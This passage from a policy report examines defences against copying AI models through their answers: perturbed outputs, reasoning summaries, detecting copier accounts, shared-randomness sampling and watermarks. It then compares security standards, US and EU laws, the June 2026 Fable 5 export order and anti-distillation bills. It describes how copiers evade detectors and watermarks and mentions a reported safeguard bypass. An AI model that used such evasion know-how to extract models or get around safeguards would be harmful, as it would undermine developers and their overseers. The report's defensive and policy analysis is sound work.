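| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, coding (HumanEval+) | Teacher as customers see it, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
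| none | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that hurt the student model much, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that coding ability survives because a program contains its own reasoning. Paraphrasing looks like the worst option, since it protected nothing and broke some of the code that customers received.

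The last row is odd, though, because hiding the teacher's working after it has solved a problem should not make the final answer worse. The fall from 78.4 to 12.6 suggests that the software also lost or damaged many of the answers. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on bad answers.

The results also omit the student's score before training. Alibaba reports that the model scores about 75% on the full MATH test, so training on even the undefended answers may have made it worse. The experiment shows that these defences had little effect on the student, but it can't show how well they would protect a skill the student lacked.

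Commercial services show a summary instead of the full reasoning, which leaves the answer intact but prevents customers from checking all the working. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether summaries offer any protection, using a 3-billion-weight Llama. Copying did help this model, which averaged 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% when it copied full traces first. When trained on material derived from summaries and answers, it did less well at first, but after reinforcement learning it matched the full-trace version on the two harder tests. The same held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. These tests used small student models on maths, and nobody has published a comparable test on hacking or biology.

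Anthropic treats summaries as one of its defences. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, Anthropic's August risk report counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. The transcript threshold may be too high for a single dangerous skill, because *s1* and the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues found clear gains from about 1,000 examples. Javaheri and colleagues also point out that the tests in Anthropic's report stop before any reinforcement learning.

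A more unusual measure is to add invented tools to the model's hidden instructions, presumably so that a copy trained on the transcripts learns faulty behavior. Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does this, which came to light when its source code leaked.

### Do the results hold for other ways of copying?

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ADS, DOGe and a rewriting method against three ways of copying a model. Each copying method used 1,000 queries to a 72-billion-weight Qwen model to train a 7-billion-weight one. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy on six tests.

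| How the copier trains | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the answers directly | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| on comparisons of its own answers with the teacher's | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| on answers to generated follow-up questions | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |

The largest effect is 3.5 points, and two of the nine defended students did better than their undefended versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a defence's effect depends on the attack. But this benchmark has the same weakness as Jiang's, because its students may have little to gain from more answers. In a separate run with Llama models, students trained directly on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers scored 60.7, 61.1 and 60.5. A defence can't reduce the benefit of training much when a hundred times more answers brings no measurable improvement.

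### Spotting the accounts

A provider can also leave its answers unchanged and try to detect customers who are copying the model. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two of them caught every batch from the copier who generated follow-up questions, and the third caught none. Against the copier who trained directly on answers, the detectors caught between 0 and 5% of batches. That copier's questions came mostly from a collection of real user chats, so little distinguished them from ordinary queries.

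The false-alarm rates come from just four batches of honest traffic. Two detectors flagged none of the four, which could easily happen even if they wrongly flagged one honest batch in five.

The main risk to honest users is being wrongly flagged. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fake ones, about the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign. A detector that catches every fake account and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 125,000 accounts, 100,000 of them honest. A provider could ask the flagged customers for identification rather than ban them, but some would leave.

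Examining many accounts together should work better than judging each one alone. Javaheri and colleagues think providers currently do this mostly after the fact, because copiers spread their queries across accounts in different places.

### Giving different accounts the same luck

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to defend against copiers with many accounts without making ordinary customers worse off. A model uses random numbers to pick its tokens. The method, LADS, groups questions by meaning and gives every account the same random numbers for its first question in a group, another shared set for its second, and so on.

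Each account on its own sees answers exactly as random as before, but a copier who pools answers from many accounts gets many near-duplicates. In the simplest case, where every account asks for the same thing, 100 accounts with 1,000 queries each yield only 1,000 different answers instead of 100,000. The copy's error from having too little data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so here it would be ten times larger.

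| Student and test | Before training | Ordinary answers | With LADS | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GSM8K | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

This is the most informative of these tests, because it reports the students' scores before training, and because copying clearly helped. The students still kept more than half of what they would otherwise have gained. The paper's text gives the first student's remaining gain as 11.2 points, but its table gives 19.1, which means a smaller effect.

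The experiment also favours the defence, because the copier asked every question in ten different wordings and LADS makes that kind of repetition worthless. LADS would do much less against someone whose questions all differ, like the 1,000 varied ones in *s1*. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that it gets weaker as the questions cover more groups, and that a copier who worked out the grouping could get around it.

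Calling the defense "lossless" also assumes that each honest customer has one account. A university that tests a model from many accounts would get less varied answers without knowing why, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving such users separate access.

### Watermarks that show up in the student

A text watermark is meant to prove copying after it has happened. One common kind uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a quarter of the vocabulary, then adds 2 to the logits of those tokens, which multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.4. If together they would normally come up 25% of the time, they come up 71% of the time with the watermark. A student model trained on such text may learn to favor the same tokens slightly.

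Even a slight preference would be detectable in enough text. If the student chooses the secret tokens 27% of the time over 10,000 tokens, that is 200 more than expected, which would happen by chance about once in 500,000 times. The drawback is that customers occasionally get a badly chosen word. If the model was 99% sure of a token outside the secret quarter, the chance of a different token rises from 1% to between 2% and 3% if a quarter of the alternatives are secret tokens, and to about 7% if all of them are.

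Liu and colleagues tested this kind of watermark on the same three ways of copying. The table gives the probability of seeing a signal this strong by chance, so a small number should mean the student copied.

| How the copier trains | Student that never saw the watermark | Student trained on watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| on the answers directly | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| on comparisons | 0.028 | 0.177 |
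| on answers to follow-up questions | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

In the last row, the test gave odds of one in 38 million against a student that had never seen a watermarked answer, perhaps because some phrases it used often happened to match the secret lists. A provider relying on that number would have accused an innocent developer. In the other two rows, the test missed the copying. Two other watermarks did no better overall, although with only 1,000 answers the students may not have had enough text to pick up a signal.

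Another method checks how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the original to 508 questions. It ranked a real copy above a model that wasn't a copy in only 2 of 12 comparisons, which is worse than chance. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored highest. The same company trained that model and the original, so the result shows how easily similar training can be mistaken for copying with this method.

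A copier can also reword the answers before training. Liu and colleagues found that translating them into French and back weakened the watermark's already faint signal but also lowered the student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

### What can a provider expect?

Defences mostly make copying somewhat more expensive. Suppose reasoning traces run to 10,000 tokens each and cost $25 per million tokens. A defence that forces a copier to make twice as many queries raises the price of 1,000 traces from $250 to $500, and of 800,000 traces from $200,000 to $400,000, but neither increase would stop a company.

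Detecting the accounts used to collect answers can delay copying, but mainly for large campaigns, because tens of millions of exchanges are hard to hide. In February, Anthropic reported about 700 exchanges per account. At that rate, someone who wants one narrow skill could collect 1,000 answers with two accounts. Monitoring therefore protects a model's general ability better than it protects any single dangerous capability, even though protecting the dangerous capability matters more for safety.

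A provider's own records of who asked what currently seem more useful as evidence that someone trained a copy than a watermark test, which can give false positives.

Prevention seems to require refusing to answer. Claude Fable's cyber safeguards made Zhipu give up on using it for hacking exercises, and Javaheri and colleagues consider that kind of narrow block worth the drawbacks for customers. But Zhipu then used other models, so refusing works only if every model of similar ability refuses too. Refusing dangerous questions also leaves harmless answers in neighbouring fields available, and in the chemistry experiment those were enough to recover a third of the gap.

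## What do security standards and laws protect today?

Nearly all standards and laws on stolen AI models protect the weights, but very few protect the models' answers. They rarely mention smaller artifacts such as adapters, steering vectors or activation logs, so whether they cover these depends on how one reads terms like "parameters" and "model". No US statute specifically addresses distillation, although at least three bills in Congress would.

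It helps to try the rules on one example. Suppose a US company has trained a closed model with 1.8 trillion weights, using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and sells its answers to customers. Three things get out:

- a 4-bit copy of the whole model, about 1 terabyte
- an adapter that makes the model better at breaking into networks, about 200 megabytes
- a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, about 5 gigabytes of text

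A compressed copy of a model would work almost as well as the original, while an adapter is of little use without its base model (see the sections on compression and adapters). The original model's answers could teach a student model some of its skills.

### Standards for securing models

RAND's 2024 study set out five levels of security for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It uses "weights" to mean the parameters a model learns in training. A 4-bit copy of the model counts, since it holds the same parameters less precisely, and a checkpoint saved late in training should count too. An adapter also consists of learned parameters, but a security team that thinks of the weights as one large file could easily overlook it.

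The term "learned parameters" covers a steering vector that a company trains but not one it calculates from average hidden states, even though the two files are the same size and may do the same thing. It also doesn't cover a model's answers, embeddings or activation logs.

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Its definition includes quantization and distillation methods but excludes weights and raw datasets. The 2026 report therefore covers the company's method for making a good 4-bit copy, while the 2024 report covers the copy itself. Neither covers the hacking exercises the company used to train the adapter, unless the way it selected them was new.

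The two frameworks are meant to be used together, and a company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Insights are harder to guard because some can be passed on in a short conversation. They are also worth less to most thieves, because using a stolen training method takes computing power, data and engineers, while a stolen weight file works immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning and prompting, as one exception that matters for dangerous capabilities. These techniques are cheap enough that a small team could use them to get more out of a public model.

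This framework covers a model's answers only as a channel through which an insight might leak. For example, an outsider may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times.

The broadest of the three standards is a preliminary draft from March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote it for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. It fills in RAND's fifth level, where the attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts with years to spend and up to $1 billion. Its list of critical assets has four parts:

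- "covered models", meaning any model that passes a capability threshold the organization sets
- research and software that could help an adversary develop a comparable model
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model
- outputs, which an attacker could use "to distill or reverse engineer" one

The list doesn't name adapters, checkpoints or compressed copies. A capability threshold works well for a checkpoint or a 4-bit copy, because the company can test either like any other model. An adapter has no capability to test until someone attaches it to its base model.

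The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, answering questions and studying the model's internals, inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single building. Only approved and signed software can run there. Adapters and activation logs would therefore start out well protected, regardless of whether the draft's definitions cover them. They become more exposed if researchers move them to the wider company network, which has no outside connections but lets people run experimental code.

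Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues base the limit on the size of the model, and acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. The table shows how long the files in the example would take to leave if the company set the limit so that stealing the model would take 1,000 days.

| File | Limit based on the 16-bit model (3.6 gigabytes a day) | Limit based on the 4-bit copy (1 gigabyte a day) |
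|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 3.6 terabytes | 1,000 days | 3,600 days |
| 4-bit copy, 1 terabyte | 280 days | 1,000 days |
| a million answers, 5 gigabytes | 33 hours | 5 days |
| adapter, 200 megabytes | 80 minutes | 5 hours |

The draft's hard cap protects only the large files, and no useful limit would stop the adapter. The draft also asks for other measures, such as monitoring for hidden data.

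The draft suggests saving bandwidth by stripping the model's reasoning from each answer before the answer leaves the enclave. This would also prevent the best material for training a copy of the model from leaving.

The draft lists outputs as an asset, but it doesn't cover answers sold to customers, even a million of them, because those come from a kind of system it doesn't describe. It is mainly for a company that uses a very capable model internally to automate its own research. It bans outside connections, and the network it describes contains no systems that the public can reach.

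### Company frameworks and safety laws

Developers' frameworks have mostly followed RAND in concentrating on weights. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it described limits on the data leaving the systems that hold the weights. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties its security levels to how hard the weights should be to steal. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, but it lists general measures, such as access management, rather than the types of file to protect.

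Anthropic's August 2026 risk report goes further by treating copying a model through its answers as a risk, with the threshold of roughly 10,000 transcripts discussed in the previous section. By that measure, the million answers in the example would be a serious loss.

These are company policies, which the companies can rewrite. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them some legal force. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their developers, if they have over $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures its unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and it doesn't require developers to describe how they protect a model's answers.

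SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. This definition applies to a single parameter, so part of a model should count as much as the whole. An adapter fits the definition well, but a steering vector made by averaging doesn't, because training didn't adjust it.

The definition of an incident is much narrower. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. If a thief takes the 4-bit copy and just keeps it, that part of the law doesn't require the company to report the theft.

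New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much of California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That provision would have put safety duties on whoever built the student, without protecting the teacher's answers. It would also have missed nearly all the students described in earlier sections, some of which cost a few dollars to train.

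The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to protect "unreleased model parameters". They must keep a register of the devices and places where they store the parameters, encrypt stored copies and watch for copying. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. It should therefore extend to the 4-bit copy, old checkpoints and helpful-only versions, none of which the company has released. The Code also mentions limiting output rates to stop parameters from leaking through an interface, but it doesn't deal with customers who train on the model's answers.

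The Code also has a version of the public baseline, which exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of some model that anyone can download. The exemption doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at every dangerous skill. A closed model might score lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests but still be better at virology.

### The export rule of 2025

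Export controls are the other main legal tool, and the US government has changed its policy on them twice. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports and required a licence to export the parameters of some closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, including fine-tuning. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

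Fine-tuning counted toward the licensing threshold, so a finished model could need a licence when its base model didn't. If pretraining took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning another 10²⁵, only the finished model, at 1.05 × 10²⁶, would have needed one. Yet a thief who had the base model could repeat the reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the total computing.

The 4-bit copy in the example would clearly have needed a licence, because rounding doesn't change the number of operations used in training. The adapter probably would have needed one too, because its numbers are parameters and training it continued the model's training, though the company could have argued that the rule covered only complete models. The rule didn't cover answers.

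The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (June 2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, published the same month by the law firm Mayer Brown, instead describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government had no working control aimed at model weights when it decided a year later to restrict something broader.

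### Eighteen days in June

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It explained this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

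The government was worried that someone could get around Fable's safeguards through the ordinary interface. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the safeguards could be bypassed, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Neither side's account had much to do with theft.

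Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters avoid the usual public rulemaking process. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor match for an order that covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers.

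On 23 June, a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Under the final letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any kind of export of the two models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments before the controls were lifted, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

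### Is an answer an export?

The withdrawal left open whether a company exports anything when its US model answers a prompt from someone abroad, which matters for the million answers.

Rozenshtein separates three things an export control could cover. The first is the weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology. A control on weights would include the 4-bit copy, but it wouldn't affect ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. It would mostly affect foreign employees, some of whom the company may need to fix the problem that worries the government.

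The second is dangerous output. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so a working cyberweapon that a model writes for a foreign customer might count. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter named the models, not particular outputs, and didn't identify any controlled items that the outputs would help someone build. This approach also wouldn't require a licence for a lot of what a copier wants, such as the harmless chemistry answers in the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

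The third is access to the running model, which the June letter restricted. According to Mayer Brown, that was new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said for years that using software over the internet isn't an export, and it still had three official opinions to that effect on its website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

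The House seems to have understood the law the same way. On 12 January 2026, it voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes the bill as a response to the department's view that cloud computing services aren't exports. The House would have had little reason to grant this power if Commerce already had it. The vote is fairly good evidence but not proof, because legislatures sometimes pass a law just to confirm a power that an agency claims.

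For foreign users inside the United States, the argument depends on the word "release". Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Commerce explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. Someone who uses Fable sees the text of its replies, but not the weights, architecture or code.

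The Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to respond that access to a model may amount to a release of the model if customers can distill it by training a copy on its replies. The essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people can hardly read. Someone can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations explicitly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a release, just as the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code one.

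This argument is convincing when one customer asks a few questions, but less so when someone collects a million answers. Reverse engineering recovers something like the original code, while distillation never recovers the weights but can transfer the ability, which is what the government is trying to control. Copying a model with millions of answers has also become routine, whereas the essay describes recovering source code as difficult and inefficient.

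Still, the test under the existing rules is whether a transaction reveals technology, and none of the million answers does so on its own. To treat the whole collection as an export, Commerce would have to say how many answers are too many, and for whom. The June letter avoided setting that limit by banning all the answers.

The object-code analogy also applies only to people inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. But an overseas customer who receives a model's answers gets neither source code nor object code, so those answers aren't necessarily exports of the model.

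Sanctions law may not cover a model's answers, even though US sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. The main sanctions statute doesn't allow the government to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably fall into that category. According to the Harvard essay, sanctions law is an even weaker basis for restrictions than export law.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the dispute, but it has been in the Senate since 13 January (Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). Even if it passes, it would only give the Commerce Department the power to control remote access, and the department would still have to decide which models to restrict and whether to treat a hospital asking one question the same as a laboratory collecting a million answers.

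China has proposed a much clearer rule. Its commerce ministry's draft list of October 2026 would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models. The restrictions would apply to a Chinese company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If the company in the example were Chinese, it would need permission to send the 4-bit copy to a foreign data centre, but not to sell the million answers.

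### Bills against distillation

The bills in the US Congress would punish whoever collected a model's answers, rather than focus on whether the model's owner exported something. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, dates from 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026) by a vote of 43 to 0, with amendments (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). It still hadn't become law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

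As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier's querying also has to meet one of three conditions:

1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorized accounts.
3. It breaks terms of use that forbid using the answers to train another model.

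Investigators could infer the purpose from signs such as the number of queries, their concentration on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. These are sensible signs for finding someone who wants one narrow skill, because they don't rely on volume alone. Unlike the other rules described here, the definition would also cover harmless chemistry answers collected to build a hazardous model, because it ignores whether the answers themselves are dangerous.

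The third condition is the controversial one. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the bill in general but considers the definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. A student in France who uses a few hundred answers to train a small text classifier, against the provider's terms, would meet the same definition as a company that collected 150 million exchanges through fake accounts. The bill's term "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, whatever country they are in, so the student could in principle end up on a public list of attackers, although the government would be unlikely to pursue such a case.

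The definition is also too narrow in places. It concerns querying, so it doesn't cover someone who breaks into a server and copies the weights or an adapter. It also seems to miss people who buy transcripts from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the buyer hasn't queried anything. The bill targets brokers who sell access to accounts but doesn't mention those who sell old conversations. One of its three tests for a closed model is that the owner provides access through an interface, which would exclude a model the company only uses internally. The committee's amendments may have changed some of this.

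The penalties apply only to foreigners. The government would publish the list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what US companies can sell them. It could also freeze their property in the United States. A large company that wants chips and foreign customers has more reason to care about these penalties than two people who collect 1,000 answers to build a hacking tool.

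Two newer bills would work alongside this one or replace it. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Weeks later, Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced the BLADE Act. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), it would also create a public list and direct the Commerce and Treasury departments to impose export controls and sanctions on everyone listed. The House bill gives the government more discretion over these measures.

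The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. This definition might be the most useful part of the Act, given the trouble with the House bill's definition.

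For now, US companies have some protection under general laws on computer fraud and trade secrets, but the Center for Data Innovation doubts that these laws are enough against large campaigns linked to a foreign state.

### Artifacts against regimes

The table compares the main texts. "Probably" means the wording seems to cover the artifact, although the text doesn't name it. The export rule is no longer in force, and the last column describes a bill as introduced.

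| Artifact | RAND, 2024 and 2026 | SL5 draft | EU Code | California SB 53 | 2025 export rule | House distillation bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Checkpoint or base model | yes | if past the capability threshold | yes | yes | if past 10²⁶ operations | no |
| Part of the weights | probably | probably | probably | yes | probably | no |
| Adapter | probably | unclear | probably | probably | probably | no |
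| Steering vector, trained | probably | unclear | probably | probably | unclear | no |
| Steering vector, averaged | no | unclear | no | no | no | no |
| Stolen embeddings, hidden states and caches | no | probably, as outputs | no | no | no | no |
| Answers and reasoning | no | yes, inside the company | no | no | no | yes, if collected against the rules |
| Training methods | yes (2026) | yes | no | no | no | no |

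Every standard, law and rule about protecting models covers a 4-bit copy of the weights, and only the bill about querying models leaves it out. But the penalties for losing the copy are weak, because the standards are voluntary, California mainly requires the company to describe its security and follow that description, and the export rule is no longer in force.

By contrast, no safety law or export rule in force protects the million answers. If an American company collected them, even the House bill's penalties wouldn't apply, and the model's owner would have to rely on its contract and the general laws.

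It is least clear whether these rules cover the adapter. Its numbers are learned parameters, so most of the definitions seem to include it, but nobody wrote them with a 200-megabyte file in mind. The uncertainty grows if the company built its product on public weights, because anyone who obtains the adapter then has the whole product. The 2025 rule exempted published weights, and it isn't obvious whether a private adapter for a published model would have shared the exemption. The EU's exemption for models weaker than an open one wouldn't apply, at least for hacking, because the adapter makes the product better than the open model.
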